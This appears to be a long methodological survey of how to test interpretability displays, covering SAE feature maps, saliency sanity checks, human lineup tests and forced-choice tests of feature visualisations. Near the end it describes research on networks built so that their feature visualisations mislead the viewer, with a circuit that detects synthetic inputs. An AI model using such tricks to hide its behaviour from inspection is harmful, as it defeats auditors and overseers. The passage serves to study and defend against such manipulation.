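In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li and colleagues compared the code lobe with two null models, shuffled cluster labels and random directions, and it scored far above both. This rules out the possibility that features' directions are unrelated to which features fire together, but a smooth gradient from code to prose, with no separate clump, would also pass both tests. Li and colleagues tried five measures of how often features fire together and reported the significance for the one that matched the geometry best. Strictly, they should also have picked the best of the five for each null version. Omitting this step could not matter with margins this large, but it could for a weaker pattern such as the plant group.

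To test for clumping in general, they compared the cloud of directions with a Gaussian of the same covariance. They reduced the directions to 100 principal components and estimated the cloud's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, from each point's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A Gaussian has the highest possible entropy for its covariance, so a lower entropy in the cloud suggests clustering. The cloud's estimated entropy was lower, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. However, they calculated the Gaussian's entropy with an exact formula and only estimated the cloud's, and such estimates can be biased for a cloud of this size in 100 dimensions. Applying the same estimator to Gaussian samples of the same size would remove this doubt and also give a p-value.

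Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues more informally that maps of SAE features are too orderly to be noise. If a list of features and their descriptions captured everything that matters about the activations, the positions of the directions would be arbitrary and a UMAP of them would be "a random mess". Real maps have enough structure that people can explore them for hours, so the post concludes that position carries information missing from the list.

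How a UMAP looks is weak support for this, since the method can draw dense patches in a cloud of points that has no structure. The post has better evidence in Engels and colleagues' finding that the days of the week lie on a circle in the correct order. Seven points on a circle have 360 possible orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so random placement would produce the correct one with a probability of about 0.003.

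Together with the lobe tests, this makes pure noise an implausible explanation. But the order could come from either the model or the text, in which neighbouring days presumably appear together more often than distant ones. The post describes the same problem in a hypothetical space where sentences sit closer together the more similar their meanings are, and clusters appear because the world and the dataset contain them. Li and colleagues' nulls for the lobes don't settle the question either, because neither involves an untrained model. They do report that features with similar directions tend to fire together, and that this tendency is weaker at layer 0 of Gemma than at layer 12. This hints that the layers in between contribute, though the SAEs for layers 0 and 12 were trained separately.

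### Random networks and saliency maps

Several years before SAEs became popular, researchers were already using random networks to check saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the maps at each stage. If a map stays the same after the weights are replaced, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

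The simplest method colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how much a small change to that pixel would change the output. These gradient maps changed when the network's weights changed. Guided Backpropagation gives crisper pictures by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, but its maps hardly changed. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled image labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced very similar pictures.

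Another method, Integrated Gradients, had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the values were scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from before and after randomisation were still correlated when they ignored the signs, but that the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when they kept them. The method therefore passes only if the sign is part of what the map is supposed to show.

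Later critics agreed that a map should depend on the model, but questioned what failing the test meant. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is usually the only object in its image. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so accurate maps of the trained and random networks could look alike. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network had to use a particular feature of the image. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed the test, as did plain gradients.

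Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with scoring methods by how much their maps change. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between corresponding patches of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is close to zero and the test records a large change. A method that outputs pure noise would get one of the best scores. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

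Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising layers from the output down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with connections that carry activations past some layers, the output scores for 1,000 classes stayed correlated with the originals after the researchers randomised a layer. They also blurred parts of the image to test whether blurring the parts marked as important changed the output most. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients on this test.

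Adebayo and colleagues' test can still detect a map that doesn't depend on the model, provided that the task leads the trained and random networks to respond to different things. It is a poor way to rank methods that do depend on the model, because a map that changes more when the network is randomised isn't necessarily more accurate.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

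- the ordinary trained model
- a copy in which every weight is random, with the mean and variance of each weight matrix unchanged
- a similar copy that keeps the trained embeddings
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random embedding, so that "plant" is never represented the same way twice

For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a language model explain each one from examples that activate it. They then gave the language model passages with some tokens marked and had it predict from the explanation whether those were the tokens that activated the feature. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

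The curves for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control was near chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored noticeably lower than the trained one, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separate trained from random one-layer models. The scores can also fail to reveal a poor SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with a very small dictionary rebuilt the activations much less accurately but had about the same explanation scores.

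The copies with randomised weights resembled the trained model more than the untrained checkpoint did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights, and their randomisation preserved the trained sizes. If so, someone who compares a trained model only with its untrained checkpoint could mistake a difference in weight size for a difference in learned structure.

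What did separate trained from random models was how many different tokens each feature responded to. For a given feature, let $q_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. The entropy of these shares is

$$H=-\sum_t q_t\log q_t.$$

A feature that fires only on "plant" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on "plant", "seed", "garden" and "crop" has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose from early to late layers in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. In the published samples, for example, one feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on "papers" and another on "trainers", while a feature at layer 8 of the trained model fires on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

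The control also had high entropy, with features that fired on many tokens for no describable reason, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations, and an evaluator of the plant group should look for this combination. If every highlighted token in a dashboard is "plant", the dashboard could have come from a random network, even if the label fits well.

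These results come from one family of models, mostly with one random seed. Heap and colleagues' finding is about average scores, which can be equal even when the features are quite different. They do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random models.

### When a random network gives the same result

The main objection to these comparisons is that a random network passes on real structure from its inputs, so a pattern isn't necessarily meaningless just because a random network also produces it.

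For a single layer, some algebra supports the objection. Suppose that an activation vector is $x=Dz+\text{noise}$, where $z$ is a sparse list of properties and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\,\text{noise}.$$

The list $z$ is unchanged, and each property now has a new direction, a column of $WD$. An SAE may still be able to recover the same properties. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that random networks produce non-trivial representations.

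Heap and colleagues' control fits this account. It has all the trained weights but no consistent link between tokens and embeddings, and its explanation scores fall almost to chance. The random networks keep that link and score well, even though they have no trained weights except, in one version, the embeddings. So the "papers" feature in a random network does detect the word "papers", and its label is accurate.

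The objection is weaker for sparsity and reconstruction scores. Heap and colleagues passed both structured data and Gaussian noise through a small random network and trained SAEs on the outputs. Before the data passed through the network, SAEs could describe the structured data with far fewer active features than the noise, but afterwards the gap was much smaller. A random network can make structureless input look sparse, so a good reconstruction with few features may partly reflect the architecture. Random networks may also pass on language unusually easily, because individual words are rare and meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, and Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts need not be sparse in the input.

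*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment that separates what a network's embeddings contain from what its later layers add. The experiment trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing the embeddings through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The model appears to have a rich map of the world when the probes are compared with guessing, but the layers after the embeddings contributed only a small part of it. The embeddings were also trained, so if the trained layers had done no better than the random ones, that would not have meant that the model had failed to learn geography.

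The same reasoning applies to the plant map. If an SAE trained on a randomised Gemma with its original embeddings produced an equally strong plant group, the viewer could not conclude that the layers between the embeddings and the SAE created the group in the real model. That group would still exist, and later layers might still use it. If an equally strong group also appeared with randomised embeddings, the group in the real model would not be evidence that Gemma had learned anything about plants.

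## Asking people to pick the real plot out of decoys

A randomisation test needs a statistic chosen in advance, such as the average number of plant neighbours. But people look at maps partly to find things they did not expect, and a viewer may notice a ring or a gap that nobody has a formula for. A lineup replaces the statistic with a viewer's judgement. The viewer sees a page of plots, one showing the real data and the rest showing null data, and has to pick out the real one.

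Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed the method in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (2009) and modelled it on the police lineup. They treat each feature a viewer might notice in a plot as a statistic, and there are too many of these to list beforehand. Someone who notices two clusters and then tests for them has chosen the test to fit the data, so the p-value means little. A lineup avoids this because a viewer who sees clusters everywhere will see them in the decoys too. The error rate therefore covers every pattern the viewer might respond to.

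### Running a lineup

The procedure in Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010), *Graphical Inference for Infovis*, and in the studies that followed it, has five steps:

1. State the null hypothesis, for example that the labels on the map have nothing to do with the features' directions.
2. Generate $m-1$ null datasets, usually 19, and draw each one with the same code and settings as the real data.
3. Put the real plot at a random position among the decoys.
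4. Show the page to people who have never seen the real plot. The person showing it should not know the answer either.
5. Ask which plot differs most from the others, and what made it stand out.

If viewers pick the real plot more often than luck would explain, the evaluator rejects the null. If they don't, the real data may still differ from the null in a way that is hard to see.

Anyone who has seen the real plot even once may recognise it, so the researcher who drew the plant map can't act as a viewer. Wickham and colleagues also suggest a training exercise, the Rorschach protocol, in which an analyst describes what they see in a series of null plots. Their example is a set of nine histograms that supposedly show how accurately 500 people performed nine tasks. All nine come from simulations in which every level of accuracy was equally likely, yet an analyst can easily find apparent patterns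 in them, such as a peak around 70% on task 7. An analyst who did the same exercise with UMAP would learn how many compact patches to expect in a map of structureless points.

### The p-value and the power

If the real data are no different from the null data, one viewer has a $1/m$ chance of picking the real plot, which is 0.05 when $m=20$. Adding decoys lowers this chance but tires the viewer, so researchers usually add viewers instead. If $K$ viewers choose independently, the probability that at least $k$ of them pick the real plot by luck is

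$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{K}\binom{K}{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{K-i}.$$

With ten viewers and twenty plots, two correct picks give a p-value of 0.086 and three give 0.0115.

However, picks by viewers who look at the same page are not independent. Suppose the null is true but the real data happen to contain a stray clump. Many viewers will notice it and pick the real plot for that reason. A striking decoy would similarly draw many viewers away from the real plot. Each viewer still has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot on average, but very high and very low counts of correct picks become more common than the formula implies.

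Researchers correct for this by simulating how people would choose if the real plot were another null plot. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (Loy, Hofmann and Cook, 2017) uses such a simulation to combine results from several lineups. Each plot gets a random strength between 0 and 1, and viewers pick plots with probability proportional to strength. Under this model, if three of ten viewers shown the same lineup pick the real plot, the p-value is about 0.02.

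The correction matters more with larger groups. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, hid a plot of the 2012 US presidential election results among 19 plots of simulated results consistent with state polls. Twelve of the 72 viewers picked the real plot. The binomial formula would give a p-value of about 0.0002, while the corrected value was 0.0077. Giving each viewer different decoys would remove only part of the dependence, since they would all still see the same real plot.

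The choice of decoys can also determine the result. Loy and colleagues simulated data that broke a model's assumptions, then put the same plot of those data into five lineups with different decoys. In one lineup 48 of 75 viewers picked it, and in another none of 59 did. An evaluator who ran only one of these lineups could have concluded either that viewers can pick out the plot or that they can't, so it is better to spread viewers over several sets of decoys.

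The power of a lineup is the probability that it leads the evaluator to reject the null when the real data differ from it. With a single viewer, this is the chance that the viewer picks the real plot. If that chance is 30% and we ignore the dependence between viewers, ten viewers have a 62% chance of making the three correct picks needed for a p-value below 0.05. Twenty viewers need four correct picks and have an 89% chance of making them.

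Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read*, suggest estimating a lineup's difficulty before recruiting anyone. One of their measures lays the same grid over two plots and compares the number of points in each cell:

$$d^2=\sum_{i,j}(c_{ij}-c'_{ij})^2,$$

where $c_{ij}$ and $c'_{ij}$ are the counts in cell $(i,j)$ of the two plots. If the real plot is much further from the decoys than they are from one another, viewers will probably find it easily. The measure worked fairly well in most of their cases, but it depends on the number of cells, and what people notice also depends on the type of plot and the question.

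### How viewers compare with formal tests

Researchers can check viewers' decisions against a formal test only where a good one exists, which is also where a lineup is least needed. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013), in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*, made this comparison for linear regression. They simulated data with a known relationship and asked viewers, for example, which scatterplot had the steepest slope. According to a summary in Li, Cook and colleagues (2024), *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, viewers detected the effect of a single variable about as well as the standard test, a t-test. In another experiment, which used contaminated data that violated the t-test's assumptions, viewers did much better than the test. These results are encouraging, but the researchers told viewers what to look for, which they wouldn't do in an ordinary lineup.

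Li, Cook and colleagues ran a larger comparison with a more open question, asking people to choose whichever plots looked most different. They used residual plots, which show the errors left after fitting a model. If the model is adequate, the points form an even band with no pattern. The researchers gave the real plot one of two faults: a curve that the model had missed, or errors whose spread varied across the plot. They also varied the strength of the fault and the number of points (50, 100 or 300). 443 people recruited through an online service gave 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups.

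| Fault in the data | Lineups where the formal test rejected the null | Lineups where viewers rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed curve | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% |

Viewers rejected the null only once when the formal test did not, for a plot of 50 points that fanned out on both sides like a butterfly. The choices of eleven viewers gave a p-value of 0.026, and the formal test gave 0.056. Perhaps a few outliers in the small sample distorted the test's result.

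The faults were real, so the formal tests were right more often. Li, Cook and colleagues still consider the viewers' decisions more useful, because many of the faults that only the tests caught were too slight to see and would probably not affect later conclusions. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much the missed faults would affect those conclusions, and they say further work would have to establish how large a fault must be to matter.

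The case for using viewers is stronger when nobody knows which fault to expect. The formal test for curves has a setting for how complex the curve is, and at the recommended value the test lost much of its power on the most complicated shape. Viewers needed no such setting, and the same instruction worked for both curves and uneven spread. Making the formal tests stricter did not make them fully agree with the viewers, so the viewers were not simply applying the same test with a higher threshold.

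### Differences between viewers

The 2014 study by Majumder and colleagues pooled ten online experiments with 2,321 participants. Individual skill varied substantially, but age, education and country had only small effects, and the difficulty of the lineup mattered far more than any of them. On a lineup of average difficulty, their model predicted that a young American woman with a graduate degree would pick the real plot 38% of the time, compared with 34% for one who had finished only high school.

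Three of the experiments gave each person ten lineups in a row. People got faster but showed little sign of becoming more accurate. In another experiment, the position of the real plot on the page made no detectable difference. An evaluator therefore gains more by recruiting several viewers and varying the decoys than by balancing the group by age or education.

Viewers have to understand the type of plot. Loy and colleagues used plots in which points lie along a straight line if the data follow an expected distribution. Some people picked the plot with the straightest line, which was the opposite of what the researchers were looking for, and the reasons they gave showed the mistake. All of these studies used fairly simple statistical graphics, so their detection rates may not carry over to a UMAP of 16,384 points. An evaluator could check this by including an easy lineup with an obvious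 planted cluster.

### A lineup for the plant map

To test whether plant labels are related to directions, the evaluator runs UMAP once on the features' directions and marks in red the 200 features whose labels match the list of plant words. For each decoy, the evaluator shuffles the labels and marks the 200 points that now have plant labels. UMAP doesn't use the labels, so all twenty panels can share one layout, with the same grey background and different red points.

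If sixty of the red points form a compact patch, most viewers should find the real panel. They would almost certainly miss the weak pattern that the earlier randomisation test detected, in which about 52 of the plant features' 3,000 neighbour links went to other plant features, compared with an expected 36. A lineup is therefore better for testing whether viewers can see a group on the map, while the randomisation test is better for finding out whether any relationship exists.

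The evaluator has to remove hover labels, cluster names, legends, titles and axis numbers. Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) note in *Colour Blinded by the Noise* that lineups leave out context so that people respond to what they see and not to their prior beliefs. A viewer who could read "seeds" and "gardens" would judge the words instead of the arrangement. Colour can stay if it means the same thing in every panel. If the tool colours clusters that an algorithm found, the evaluator must rerun the algorithm on each null dataset. The panels also need the same zoom, point size and drawing order, since red points on top of grey ones in only one panel would reveal which plot is real.

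A badly chosen null can also reveal which plot is real. Suppose plant features fire more often than most, and frequently firing features sit near the middle of the map. The red points would then be more central in the real panel than in the decoys, and viewers would pick it for a reason unrelated to plants. The evaluator can remove this clue by swapping labels only between features that fire about equally often.

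A lineup without red points, which tests whether the map contains any groups, has a similar problem. The decoys might be made from Gaussian points with the same covariance as the real directions. If the real directions all have length 1 and the Gaussian points vary in length, the maps could look different even if neither contains groups. Rescaling the Gaussian points to length 1 before running UMAP would remove the difference in length.

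ConceptViz positions features by the wording of their labels, and shuffling can't provide a useful null for a map like this. If the evaluator shuffles the labels but keeps the old layout, the real panel will stand out because the layout put similar labels together. If the evaluator runs the layout again after shuffling, the same labels produce the same picture, so viewers can't tell the real panel from the decoys.

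If the evaluator chose the topic of plants because its points formed a tight patch, showing the plots to new viewers doesn't correct for that choice. Each decoy would also have to show the topic with the tightest patch in its own shuffle, as in the randomisation test.

### Interpreting a correct pick

A correct pick shows that the real plot looks different from the decoys, but viewers may respond to a different feature from the one the evaluator cares about. Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, describe work by VanderPlas and Hofmann on lineups that contain two competing signals, such as a trend and a set of clusters. The plot's design affected which signal people noticed. On the plant map, one red point alone in a corner could attract more attention than a patch of sixty. VanderPlas and Hofmann's work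 also shows how hard it can be to generate decoys that differ from the real plot only in the feature under test.

Hullman and Gelman object that the null may be naive or obviously false, and rejecting it then teaches little. For instance, few people would expect SAE directions to be Gaussian noise. The analyst also chooses the null, and this freedom means a lineup is not equivalent to an exact statistical test. They regret that lineups have become so closely associated with testing whether a difference is zero. In their view, viewers compare every exploratory plot with some model of what they expect, and they learn more when that model is serious.

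Conversely, people may see a pattern clearly in the real plot but fail to pick that plot because the decoys show the same pattern. In a course example from CUSO (2015), a network of universities in western Switzerland, 48 wasps of four types appeared as four groups on a two-dimensional plot. The plotting method searches 40 measurements of gene activity for the view that best separates the given groups. With so many measurements and so few wasps, it can find a good separation in noise. Li, Cook and colleagues cite a published plot of this kind as over-interpreted, and Mason and colleagues point to a lineup in which noise produced an interesting pattern. They conclude that lineup results are a poor measure of whether a pattern is visible. But this makes lineups useful to an evaluator who wants to know whether a visible pattern means anything, because a viewer who can't tell the real plot from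 the decoys has no grounds for trusting the groups in it.

When viewers can pick out the real plot, their reasons and new decoys from a second model can help show how it differs from the original decoys. Loy and colleagues plotted a line for each of 65 London schools, relating pupils' exam results to an earlier reading test. The decoy lines came from a model in which every school had the same underlying slope. Over five lineups, 44 of 321 viewers (14%) picked the real plot, and those who mentioned the spread of the lines were right most often. The researchers then drew new decoys from a model that let the slopes vary between schools. With these, 18 of 344 viewers (5%) picked the real plot, the rate expected from guessing, so varying slopes were enough to explain the difference people had seen.

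An evaluator could do the same with the plant map. If viewers can pick the real panel out of decoys with shuffled labels, the evaluator could next use decoys that show the features for other everyday topics, such as furniture or weather, with the same number of red points. If viewers can no longer find the plant panel, the plant features are probably no more tightly grouped than those for other topics, and the patch needs no explanation specific to plants.

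## Asking people to predict what a unit responds to

A viewer can pick the real plot out of a lineup without learning anything about how the network behaves. To test whether people learn this from a display, a researcher can ask them to make predictions from it. If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who has studied it should be able to say which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The researcher finds the right answer by running both photographs through the network, and a participant who guesses will be right about half the time.

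Vision researchers have used this forced-choice test on feature visualisations, which they had reasons to doubt. Plain optimisation produces noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints to make them easier to look at, and some of what a viewer sees may come from those constraints. Authors often choose which units to publish. An image that maximises a unit's activation also gives little information about inputs that activate it at, say, 70% of its maximum.

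### Photographs as the baseline

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran what they believe was the first test of this kind on units in the middle of a network. They used Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs. They treated each channel as a unit and averaged its activation over all positions in the image.

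In each trial, the screen showed nine reference images that activate the unit strongly on one side and nine that activate it least on the other. Two photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant clicked on the one they expected to activate the unit more, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the answer.

Ten people took part. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images, made by a widely used method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017, and close to 50% of the time with no reference images. Borowski and colleagues also included, as a simple baseline, a condition in which the references were ordinary ImageNet photographs that activate the unit strongly. Participants scored 92% with these photographs, and were also more confident and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster than with the synthetic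 images. Without this baseline, the study would have looked like a clear success for feature visualisation.

A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, participants scored 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With nine images from each end of the activation range, they scored 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs, so the extra examples helped much more when they were photographs.

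Photographs may have had an unfair advantage over synthetic images because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs, so a display should help with those. That is a good answer for anyone choosing between the two displays, but synthetic images might still carry other information that this task didn't require.

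### Choosing units, participants and checks

Researchers can choose to test units whose visualisations look clear. Borowski and colleagues compared randomly chosen units with units picked for being easy to interpret. Participants were only slightly more accurate on the picked units, and the difference was not significant for either kind of reference image. This is mildly reassuring about published examples, although an experiment with ten people could easily miss a moderate difference.

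They also expected people who knew about neural networks to do better, but found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. This makes sense if the task mostly involves spotting what some images have in common. The finding allowed later studies to recruit online, where participants are cheaper but need more checking.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) describe how they screened participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In their main experiment, participants who saw reference images had up to five attempts to get all four trials in a practice block right. The researchers hid three very easy trials among the real ones to catch people who were not paying attention. They also excluded anyone who rushed the instructions or always clicked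 on the same side. They fixed these rules before collecting data, so they could not choose them afterwards to drop participants who spoiled the result.

They repeated the comparison of photographs and synthetic images online, with similar checks and 130 people per condition. Accuracy was 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. The gap was about twice as large as in the laboratory, so the original finding was not due to its ten participants being unusual.

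The scores also depend on how extreme the test photographs are. Borowski and colleagues chose photographs that activated each unit most and least strongly, because they wanted to measure the best that people could do. An accuracy of 92% therefore means that people can tell these two groups apart, not that they can predict 92% of what the unit does.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

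Supporters of feature visualisation claim that its advantage over photographs is that it separates the features that activate a unit from those that merely appear alongside them. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will include whole dog faces. An optimised image should contain only the eyes, because nothing else raises the activation.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a test for this claim. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a grey or coloured square with sides 40% as long as the image's. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knew the unit responded to eyes would choose the copy in which the eyes were visible.

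The experiment covered 18 units and had five conditions, with 50 online participants in each and 18 main trials per person. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic reference images and between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The synthetic images had no detectable advantage over these alternatives, although this task should have suited them best.

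Participants without references scored 60%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, because the covered photographs themselves contain clues. Covering the main object in a scene usually changes an activation more than covering a piece of sky. A rule that always chose the copy with more of the main object visible was right 63% of the time, and so was a rule that chose the copy whose covered patch had less variation. Participants who saw the visualisations scored 67%, about 4 percentage points more than these rules, which ignore the unit entirely. Comparing 67% only with 50% would have attributed to the visualisations a benefit that came mostly from the test images.

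Low effort probably doesn't explain the result, because two of the researchers did every trial and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. But the task may have been too coarse to test the claim. A large square often covers an eye and most of the face around it, so knowing whether the unit responds to the eye or the face would not always help.

### How many answers a study needs

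When a study finds no difference between two displays, the evaluator has to ask how large a difference it could have missed. Suppose that the true accuracies are 65% and 70%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. If every trial is independent, the number needed in each condition is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

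Here 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. With $p_1=0.65$ and $p_2=0.70$,

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.2275+0.21)}{0.0025}\approx 1{,}370.$$

At 18 trials each, that would take 77 people per condition. But trials from the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person does $m$ trials and the correlation between two of their answers is $\rho$, the evaluator must multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$. A correlation of 0.05 gives a factor of 1.85, so each condition needs about 2,540 trials from 141 people.

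Trials also share units. If all the trials use the same 18 units, recruiting more people makes the results for those units more precise but adds hardly any information about the thousands of others in the network. An evaluator who wants to generalise has to test more units too.

The covering experiment had 900 main trials per condition. Even if these trials had been independent, the experiment would have had only about a 62% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 70%. Judging by the reported margins of error, the difference between synthetic images and photographs could be about 5 points in either direction. The experiment is good evidence against a large advantage for synthetic images, but it can't show that the two displays are equally useful.

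### Larger models and less extreme photographs

By 2023, image models had become much larger than GoogLeNet. There was some reason to hope that they would be easier to understand, because a larger network has room to give each property its own unit and so needs less superposition. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

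They based the sample size on the number of units because they wanted to compare whole models. In a pilot study, participants' accuracy differed by 10 percentage points between two models and had a standard deviation of 15 points across units. To detect a difference of that size reliably, they needed about 86 units per model. They wanted 30 answers for each unit, which keeps the standard error of a unit's accuracy below 10 points. With 40 trials per participant, 84 units with 30 answers each required exactly 63 participants for each combination of model and reference image type.

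The study collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 passed all the checks. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every model, and most of the differences between models were not significant. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, the two newest designs, did worse than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every model tested with both. One model trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input had better synthetic images than its ordinary counterpart, but photographs still helped far more.

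People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy with synthetic images. Their most confident answers were right more often than their least confident ones for two models at most, compared with almost all of the models with photographs.

The most important result came from using less extreme test photographs. For two of the models, the researchers replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and made a matching change at the other end. Only about 13,000 ImageNet photographs activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile, yet accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to 50% with synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which the researchers tested only with photographs as references. The units that people found easiest in the original task did not necessarily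 stay easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit had a separate cluster of very high activations for one kind of image, reference images from that cluster would not help people judge images from outside it. They found no such cluster, and activations tapered off smoothly. A smooth distribution could still include the kind of mixture that Bricken and colleagues found in neurons, which appears only at lower activations. But in that case the reference images would have misled people about the unit, and the low score would be fair.

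All of these studies used Olah and colleagues' method or a version of it adapted to other networks. Newer methods try to produce more recognisable pictures. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of natural images and optimises only the positions of the crests. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises the picture so that the statistics of the network's responses to it are similar to those for real images.

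Both changes address a weakness, since many of the older pictures were hard to interpret. But they also make the picture depend more on what natural images generally look like and less on the unit, so a more lifelike picture isn't necessarily more informative. The forced-choice test can settle whether it is for a given method, if the test includes photographs as a baseline and some test images that aren't extreme.

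### Networks built to mislead the viewer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2024) looked for networks in which a unit's feature visualisation has nothing to do with how the unit behaves.

Their first method adds a small circuit to a trained network. Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. A separate classifier $E$ outputs 1 if the input is a natural image and 0 if it is a synthetic one, including the noise from which optimisation starts. A new unit then computes

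$$A=\max(0,\,D-kE)+\max(0,\,F+kE-k),$$

where $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. For a photograph, $E=1$, so the first term is zero and $A=F$. During feature visualisation, $E=0$, so the second term is zero and $A=D$. The unit responds to feathers in every photograph, but anyone who visualises it sees a donut.

The classifier was right 99.5% of the time. When the researchers used this circuit on the whole last layer of Inception V1, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could swap the pictures of different units or make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that are inactive on natural images but switch on at the much higher activations that optimisation reaches. The researchers used it to make all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, with no change in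 accuracy.

Few people have a motive to manipulate a unit's visualisations, and Geirhos and colleagues present the manipulation mainly as proof that a visualisation can fail to match the unit's behaviour. But it matters to an outside auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide. Switching to photographs would not completely solve the problem, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate which photographs activate a unit most strongly.

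### Evidence from an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues compared how an ordinary Inception V1 processes photographs and feature visualisations, to find out whether anything similar happens without tampering. They used units in the last layer, which each stand for a known class such as "cat". A good visualisation of the cat unit should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

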